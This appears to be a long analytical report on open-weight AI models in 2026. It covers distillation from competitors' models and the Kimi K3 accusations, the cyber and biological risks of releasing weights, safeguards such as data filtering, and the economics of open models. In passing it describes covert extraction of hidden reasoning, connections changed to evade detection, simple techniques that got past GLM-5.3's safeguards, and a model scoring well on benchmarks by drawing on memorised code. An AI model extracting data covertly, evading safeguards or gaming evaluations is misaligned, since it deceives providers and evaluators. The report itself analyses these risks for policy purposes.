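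Copying alone should bring a student close to its teacher but not past it. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so a perfect copy would be exactly as good as the original. If the teacher can't solve a problem, the student has no correct solution to copy. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on R1's answers, with these results on two mathematics tests and a science test:

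| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model can outperform its teacher if it also learns from something else. The developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, combine several teachers, or train the student further with reinforcement learning. The teachers can also be the developer's own models rather than a competitor's. Moonshot trained separate versions of K3 for different kinds of work and levels of effort, then distilled them into a single model, according to a summary of its technical report.

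### How much distillation saves

Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation shortens the lag by. Epoch AI tried to use the Qwen results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. By its estimate, a developer without a teacher model would need several times more pre-training compute to match the students' scores on the science test, and at least hundreds of times more to match their scores on MATH. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.

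Broader evidence points to a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the gap from tenfold to 3.3-fold, the lag in the table above would fall by five months at the faster growth rate and by about ten at the slower one.

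Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. It is most useful early in post-training, when developers show a model examples of the behaviour they want, but the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. He also notes that a stronger teacher does not reliably produce a better student. The best open collection of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and researchers who replaced it with stronger models have not found a consistent improvement.

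Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a follower can have Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 grade its model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them this way would be extremely expensive and slow. The expense seems the weaker objection. At $3 per million tokens, K3's price for input, grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $4.5 million, and a company training a frontier model could afford several times that. Waiting for the grades would be harder, as would sending 1.5 trillion tokens through a competitor's service unnoticed.

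### Is it theft?

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and nobody objects, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. The big American developers forbid it in their terms of service, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) say that training on a model's output does not steal intellectual property, because the output is not copyrighted. A customer who violates terms of service they agreed to may still have broken a contract, and using false identities could raise further legal problems. Lambert says that Chinese developers trick closed models into outputting their hidden reasoning, which is much more useful for training than the final answers.

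Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects to covert extraction. Thompson, by contrast, would make it illegal for developers to forbid distillation in their terms. Lambert likes that proposal for American companies but rejects Thompson's argument for it.

The commercial complaint is easier to understand, because the leader pays for years of experiments and a follower can use the resulting model to build a competing product. But the leader sold the follower the model's answers, and it could have charged more or refused to sell them.

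### Making do with fewer chips

A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to waste less. Moonshot built Mooncake, the system that runs its models for customers, because it didn't have enough chips, according to an observer quoted by The Decoder. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in The Decoder that a small, very talented team and strong research made up for much of Moonshot's lack of computing power. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked to them that someone at OpenAI might have a few thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips to use.

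A developer with small training runs can also take more risks. If an unproven design fails, the developer loses much less than a company whose run costs ten times as much. But some designs show their value only at large scale, and testing those takes more chips than smaller developers have.

K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency is weak evidence that Moonshot is better than its American competitors at making models efficient. Moonshot measured the gain against its own K2, which came out a year earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the whole field became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, so Moonshot may only have kept pace.

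### Chips outside China

Followers may also have more chips than their spending suggests. Lambert believes Chinese developers' access to chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, increased massively in the six to nine months before K3. He calls any way around the export restrictions "smuggling", but secretly shipping a server to China is different from renting one that stays in another country. Patel says Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which makes some of the restrictions pointless.

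Chinese-made chips add to the supply. Brand says the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained its latest LongCat model entirely on them, and he thinks this is very likely true. The chips are also useful for running models, which takes up much of the compute in reinforcement learning.

Even so, Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of the export controls and because chip production in China is hard to expand quickly. The enormous data centres that American companies are building could widen it. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

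### The case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Moonshot unveiled the model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, against 32.6 billion for K2, so training it on the same amount of text would take 3.2 times as much compute. Combined with the 2.5-fold gain from better methods, this raises effective compute eightfold. On a log scale, a little over half of the increase comes from using more compute, and the share is larger if Moonshot also used more text.

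The result was close to the frontier. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count in scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

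Some of those wins may overstate K3's ability. It scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, against 35 for Fable 5. But Moonshot disclosed in K3's model card that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned after the launch that public benchmarks are becoming less useful, and that the difference at the frontier appears on really hard problems.

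### What the White House alleged

On July 22, Kratsios made two accusations against Moonshot on X. The first, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, was that the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. The second was that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale, and kept changing how it connected to them to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called this "a heist".

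*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3. Kratsios also worded his claim about chips cautiously. Even if it is true, Moonshot might have used the Thai chips for something other than K3.

Moonshot did not respond when The Next Web asked for comment. One of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Fable 5 first came out on June 9, but Anthropic had to switch it off three days later and only restored it around July 1. Moonshot therefore could have used the model for about two and a half weeks before K3 came out.

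Nobody could pre-train a model of K3's size in that time, so most of K3's abilities can't have come from Fable 5. But a developer could collect a few billion tokens of Fable 5's answers and use them late in post-training. Xian's reply also leaves out older American models, which had been available for much longer.

Outside observers disagree about how much distillation contributed. Lambert thinks it played a small part at most. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, clearly contributed but is nowhere near the whole explanation. As a possible sign of distillation, he mentions that some early testers found K3 oddly weak at hacking for a model so good at programming. That would make sense if K3 had learned from a model that refuses to help with hacking, but K3 may simply be worse at complex reasoning. Moonshot did not release its training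 data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, so outsiders can't check.

Nvidia did not respond to The Next Web about the chips either. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His argument is about policy and isn't evidence of whether Moonshot had the GB300s.

### If the leaders hid their models

If distillation explains most of the followers' success, they should fall behind soon after the leaders stop selling access to their best models. Hacking offers a rough test, because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves followers fewer answers to copy. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks before K3. That is about the same as their general lag, which suggests that followers can build an ability without copying many answers.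 However, much of hacking is ordinary programming, which closed models do help with.

Followers that rely on published research and on hiring researchers from other developers would slow down less, because hiding a model does not hide the methods behind it. They would still lose evidence of which methods are worth funding. Without a public o1, for example, other developers would have had less reason to believe that reasoning models were worth the money. Hiding a model would hardly affect followers that depend on rented or smuggled chips, but they would suffer if governments cut off the chips.

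Hiding models costs the leaders sales, which they need to pay for the next training run. They can compromise by selling their strongest models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or by using a new model internally for a while before releasing it. Epoch AI adds that the leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

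Copying answers and repeating known results can only bring followers close to the leaders. Getting more chips or inventing better methods could take them further. Lambert thinks K3 should make people more willing to believe that China could take the lead through more efficient training. Epoch AI thinks a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but doesn't rule it out if there is a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

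Open-weight developers also have the problem that competitors with ten times the chips can read their published work, including Moonshot's technical report on K3. To lead with fewer chips, a developer would have to invent a much better method and keep it secret.

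## Whether open weights help attackers more than defenders

When a developer catches up with the leaders and publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the same abilities. A hospital's security team can use the model to find holes in the hospital's network, and so can a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom. Both already had other tools, so whether the release helps attackers more depends on how much it changes what each of them can do.

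### The harm that a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. They propose assessing it with six questions:

1. Who would misuse the model, and how would that cause harm?
2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
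3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence shows that the open model adds to the risk, given those tools and defences?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the added risk?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

Researchers often describe a threat without measuring how much an open model adds to it. Suppose a study shows that an open model will explain how a dangerous virus spreads between people. If a search engine finds the same explanation in a minute, the model has added almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available in 2024 was not enough to establish the marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond existing tools, for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

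How much an open model helps attackers depends largely on what they could use instead. A model that writes convincing scam emails helps a scammer a good deal if the alternative is a search engine, but little if the alternative is a closed chatbot that will write a polite business email for anyone. It helps more if the chatbot's owner has banned the scammer.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) objects that small increments add up. If each new open model makes attacks 10% easier than the one before, ten releases make them about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A regulator that compares each model only with its predecessor would approve all ten.

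Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, in larger steps. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks. That put it ahead of the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2. Within weeks, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Comparing every release with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2024, would show the total increase. The framework allows this comparison and also includes defences, which may improve at the same time. But someone has to track the total, and a developer deciding about its own model has little reason to.

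### The gap in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

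The higher figure comes from a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on average, which was just under seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

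At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on this network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could buy about 118 runs with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, so it would be better suited to attacking thousands of badly protected targets than to breaking into one bank.

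No security staff monitored AISI's network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how the models compare with one another better than they show whether any of them could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI also warned that its results did not show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in hacking ability in April. Z.ai announced its next model only weeks later.

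### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time Z.ai would test and strengthen its safeguards, and only selected security partners would have access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Baptista and Chen reported that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

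Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It said an open world with open attack surfaces also needed an "open shield", and that volunteer developers and small security teams should have tools as good as those that closed developers give to chosen partners. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai considered more than 1,000 of its finds critical or high-severity.

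*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence when the two weeks ended.

The two-week delay gave the partners time to look for flaws and report them. But volunteers could hardly have fixed thousands of flaws in that time, and users could not have installed the fixes. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with downloaded copies.

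### Anthropic's tests, and other people's

Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build a complete, working attack without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Because of this ability, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted partners, who had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the hosting company Donweb, Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, that difference could easily be chance.

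Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters less than it seems, because people who download GLM-5.3 could get around even much stronger safeguards, a point CAISI made about GLM-5.2.

Anthropic has a commercial motive, but others reached similar conclusions. The programmer jyn had already warned in *a year to fix security* that anyone could get cheap models capable of dangerous hacking, and later added that Anthropic was right despite its financial motive. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

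The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began to show the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

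Irregular's other finding is a reason to distrust some of the high scores. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code, which can reveal a planted flaw because the altered code differs from the original. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a real program has no clean original to compare it with. Z.ai's best result, 84.5% on CyberGym, may have the same problem, because that test uses known vulnerabilities. Closed models also rely on memory, however, so the comparison between open and closed models is more trustworthy than the scores.

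The table lists the cyber lags. The last two are just the time between the closed model's release and GLM-5.3's.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 |
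| 13 attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | About 8 |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 |

The combined index is from Epoch AI in October 2026. Among the tests here, only Anthropic's shows GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, and in a six-hour test it completed 247 attack-building tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

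### Whether defenders can use the time

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, expects defenders to do well. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software, so they can check it before releasing it. Defenders also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods. Although AI has been able to write persuasive scam messages for several years, it has not transformed criminals' operations.

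Some of this is convincing, but the argument about skilled attackers leaves out unskilled ones, who have the most to gain from a model that does the difficult parts for them. Saxe himself thinks open weights suit attackers better than closed services do, because closed developers monitor attackers and block them. Another of his essays, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, includes among the dangers a fine-tuned open model that could run long romance and investment scams with very little supervision. Saxe nevertheless wants American developers to release more open weights, and closed developers to give defenders wide access to their best models.

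The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they can finish their work within it. Suppose open models are six months behind, and defenders need one month to find and fix a flaw and four more to get most users to install the update. They finish with a month to spare. If the lag falls to four months, attackers can download an equally good model a month before most users have installed the update. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change of two or three months matters and why jyn thinks that deploying fixes, rather than finding flaws, is now the hard part.

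A fix can even help an attacker. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before they send the update to users, and anyone who reads it can see what was wrong. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

People built attacks from published fixes long before AI, so AI adds risk by making this less expensive and letting more people do it. Epoch AI's result doesn't depend on any gap between open and closed models. Firefox's developers could respond by releasing updates faster, or by keeping the details of a fix private until the update is ready. Those measures would work just as well against someone using a closed model. They are much harder to apply to a hospital scanner or a factory controller, which may run for years without an update.

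### Why biology is different

A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight, and the AI model that found the flaw can often also write the fix. Attack and defence therefore improve together, and defenders get some benefit from a few months' head start.

Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. Scientists have to identify the virus, design a vaccine or drug and test it on volunteers. Companies then have to manufacture billions of doses, and health workers have to deliver them. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. A faster computer shortens the design stage but does little to speed up clinical trials or the supply of glass vials. If an open-weight model made an attack with a new virus possible six months after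 a closed one did, that would not be enough time to prepare.

Biological attackers also face obstacles that hackers do not. A language model can explain a laboratory technique but can't carry it out, and someone with no training may fail even with good instructions. Attackers also need equipment and materials, which gives governments other places to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Cities can monitor sewage for new diseases, and offices can install better air filters. These defences work whichever model an attacker used, but countries need years to build them.

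It is consistent, then, to accept an open release because of the model's hacking abilities but oppose it because of its biology abilities. Publishing the weights releases both, so the developer would first have to make the model bad at the dangerous parts of biology.

### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to undo because the underlying knowledge remains in the model. A more promising idea is to keep the model from learning that material at all.

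In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without hurting their performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

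This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the conversation or a search tool found it. A determined group could gather more text than the researchers did. A model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, which an experiment on small models can't rule out.

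Filtering training data would reduce the risk of hacking much less than the risk of biological attacks. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is fairly narrow, and most customers would not notice if a model lacked it. Hacking depends on the same understanding of programs that lets a model fix bugs, so removing that understanding would also make the model much less useful to programmers. Filtering is therefore better suited to biology, where defenders most need help. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety and recommends combining several.

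### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A developer can also estimate the worst that other people could do with a model before it publishes the weights. In 2025, OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b by making versions of the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that somebody else would try to do the same after release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

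Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish.

These tests examined what an attacker would actually have, but the result is an estimate by one company's staff using 2025 methods. Someone with better methods could get more out of the same weights in 2027.

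Comparing gpt-oss with other open models also raises the problem of small increments again. If a competitor has already published a dangerous model, the next developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed risk level is a useful check because it does not become easier to pass when competitors release stronger models. GLM-5.3 would have looked riskier than gpt-oss in the comparison with other open models, because it was a large advance on the best of them.

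### What real incidents could show

By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to the Donweb post, Nathan Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. In April, he had written in *Interconnects* that the alarm about open weights after the announcement of Mythos was misguided.

Later in October researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that there had been no major damage because testers and well-meaning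 hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, but he thought this was "borrowed time".

None of this shows whether open weights were responsible. Closed models and people can also find vulnerabilities. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but an agent is software that directs a model, which may be open or closed.

Public reports also exaggerate how common misuse of closed models is relative to misuse of open ones. If a criminal uses Claude or ChatGPT, the developer has records and can publish an account of the abuse, but if a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, any such records exist only on that server. The absence of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is some evidence that nothing catastrophic has happened, but it is weak evidence that criminals aren't using the model.

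To build a useful record, investigators would start with each serious attack and note which flaw the attackers used, when a fix became available and whether the victim had installed it. They would also record any sign that a particular model was involved, such as files on a seized computer, and assess whether the attackers could have done the same with older tools or a closed service. Insurers could add what each attack cost. The record should also include attacks that defenders stopped with the help of an open model, since otherwise it would show only how open models help attackers.

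If open weights mainly help attackers, losses from attacks should rise more after a strong open release than after an equally capable closed one, and losses caused by low-skilled attackers should rise the most. If open weights mainly help defenders, a smaller share of known flaws should lead to successful attacks, especially at small organisations that closed developers haven't chosen as partners. A few months of data would not be enough to tell, because new closed models keep arriving at the same time, but two or three years covering several open releases might be.

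In biology, a single incident could cause a pandemic, so researchers have to rely on experiments rather than wait for such a record. They can give beginners harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those an attacker would need, let half use an open-weight model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many in each group succeed.

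## What open models do to prices, profits and competition

Open models lag closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders time to fix their software and gives a closed developer time to earn back the cost of a new model before a free one can do the same work. Whether the developer can do so depends mostly on how much it can sell.

Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before selling anything, and it stays the same however many people use the model. Running the model costs money for every token. *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* (Alderson, 2026) describes closed developers as spending heavily on training and then spreading that cost over many very profitable answers. Alderson roughly estimates that a developer charging $25 per million tokens keeps about 90% of it after paying for computing power. OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest a margin nearer 60%, though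 that figure is probably calculated after subtracting other costs too, such as customer support.

### Earning back a training bill

In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $600 million to train a model. The developer charges an average of $1 per million tokens, across both the cheap tokens the model reads and the expensive ones it writes. Running the model costs 40 cents per million tokens, which leaves a margin of 60 cents.

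tokens needed = $600 million ÷ $0.60 per million tokens = 1,000 trillion tokens

| | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to sell each week | 58 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Sales, as a yearly rate | $3 billion | $1 billion |

Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies, used 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). The developer in the example would have to sell almost a quarter of that amount every week to recover its bill in four months.

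Suppose it sells 30 trillion tokens a week. It collects $936 million and makes a profit if its lead lasts twelve months, but collects only $312 million if the lead lasts four. If an equally good open model then forces its price down to 50 cents, the margin shrinks to 10 cents, and recovering the remaining $288 million takes another 96 weeks, by which time hardly anyone will still want the model.

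Real leads end more gradually than the one in this example. Alderson could hardly tell GLM-5.2 from Claude Opus in everyday programming, but found that GLM-5.2 lacked Opus's ability to read images and was much worse at searching the web. The example also leaves out the additional use that a lower price attracts.

The number of customers matters even more than the length of the lead. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's yearly sales at $65 billion and Moonshot's at $1 billion. At a 60% margin, Anthropic would earn $600 million in six days and Moonshot would earn it in a year. Both companies also have to spend this money on experiments and staff.

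### Prices when anyone can host the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights on launch day has no lead over the companies that host the model. Those companies didn't pay to train it, so they can profit by charging a little more than it costs to run.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, on August 26, 2026 and began selling access through OpenRouter at half price the same day. Other hosts offered the model within hours. According to 张's summary of research by Epoch AI, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, there were 12 such hosts after a day and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's daily sales fell by 70%. By October 12, *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 providers.

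Customers benefit because open models can offer similar capability for less money. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones. List prices can exaggerate the saving, because some open models use more tokens to finish the same job. GLM-5.2 cost less than 20% as much as Opus per token, but Alderson was confident only that it would be more than 50% cheaper for most work.

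The average price per token on OpenRouter also fell by 84% between early January and late November. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 23.2% fall on a similar service run by Vercel. These averages can fall without anyone cutting a price. If a customer moves nine tenths of its work from a model that costs $1 to one that costs 10 cents, its average price drops from $1 to 19 cents. So the figures show that customers are paying less per token, but not that competition has forced closed developers to charge less.

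### DeepSeek's price rise

On August 16, DeepSeek raised its prices, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. A million output tokens from V4-Pro had cost $0.87. The new price was $3.96 at busy times and half that at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). The price for the smaller V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at busy times. A million output tokens from Fable 5 cost $50.

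The old price of V4-Pro had been unusually low. VibecodedThis (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* that DeepSeek launched the model with a list price of $3.48 and a temporary 75% discount, then made the discount permanent at the end of May. The August price was 14% above the original list price at busy times and 43% below it at quiet times.

DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and charging more at busy times makes sense for a company that is short of chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) interpreted the increase as a sign that the company needed to make money. Both explanations may be right. But DeepSeek can't make the model more expensive everywhere, because other hosts are free to sell it for less. Competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which can rise if chips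 become scarce.

### Whose market share?

Open-weight models processed 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. In August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money spent. If open models process three quarters of the tokens for a quarter of the money, a closed token costs nine times as much as an open one on average.

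OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. In the week of November 9 it processed 182 trillion tokens. Traffic from automated agents made up about 79% of the total and cost an average of $0.12 per million tokens, while traffic from people cost $0.41. If all the remaining traffic cost $0.41 per million, customers spent about $33 million that week, a rate of $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year.

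People who use a marketplace like this are also the most likely to compare prices. Its figures leave out ChatGPT subscribers and banks that buy directly from Anthropic. But they also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers, so they miss some use of open models.

Mozilla's survey shows a gap between trying open models and relying on them. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, a gap Mozilla blames on a lack of good tools. Asked about difficulties with open models, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure and 24% named maintenance, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The developer of a closed model handles infrastructure and maintenance, and customers pay partly for this.

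Surveys of large companies give very different results from OpenRouter's data. The widely used claim that three suppliers account for 88% of business use in the US most likely comes from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. The firm had surveyed 150 technical decision-makers that summer, measuring each model's share of a company's work rather than its spending. TechBriefly (2025) reports shares of 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, or 77% together, with 9% for Meta's Llama and 1% for DeepSeek.

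Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, instead found that OpenAI ranked first, with about 56% of spending. According to The Decoder, the 100 executives in the survey expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18% each.

Each investor's survey put a company it had backed in the lead, which is a good reason to distrust the ranking. The combined share is more believable, since a16z's forecast adds up to 89%, close to Menlo's 88%. Both firms have an interest in showing that the big closed developers are hard to displace, but a16z also backs open models and signed the July open letter. The bigger weakness is that both surveys predate the strongest open models of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in August that American companies were becoming more receptive to Chinese open models, though OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated their purchases.

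### What Chinese developers earn

Six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar figure for seven firms. The table combines both sets of estimates. Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the direct cost of providing the service.

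| Company | Yearly sales, in billions of dollars | Company value divided by yearly sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 | |
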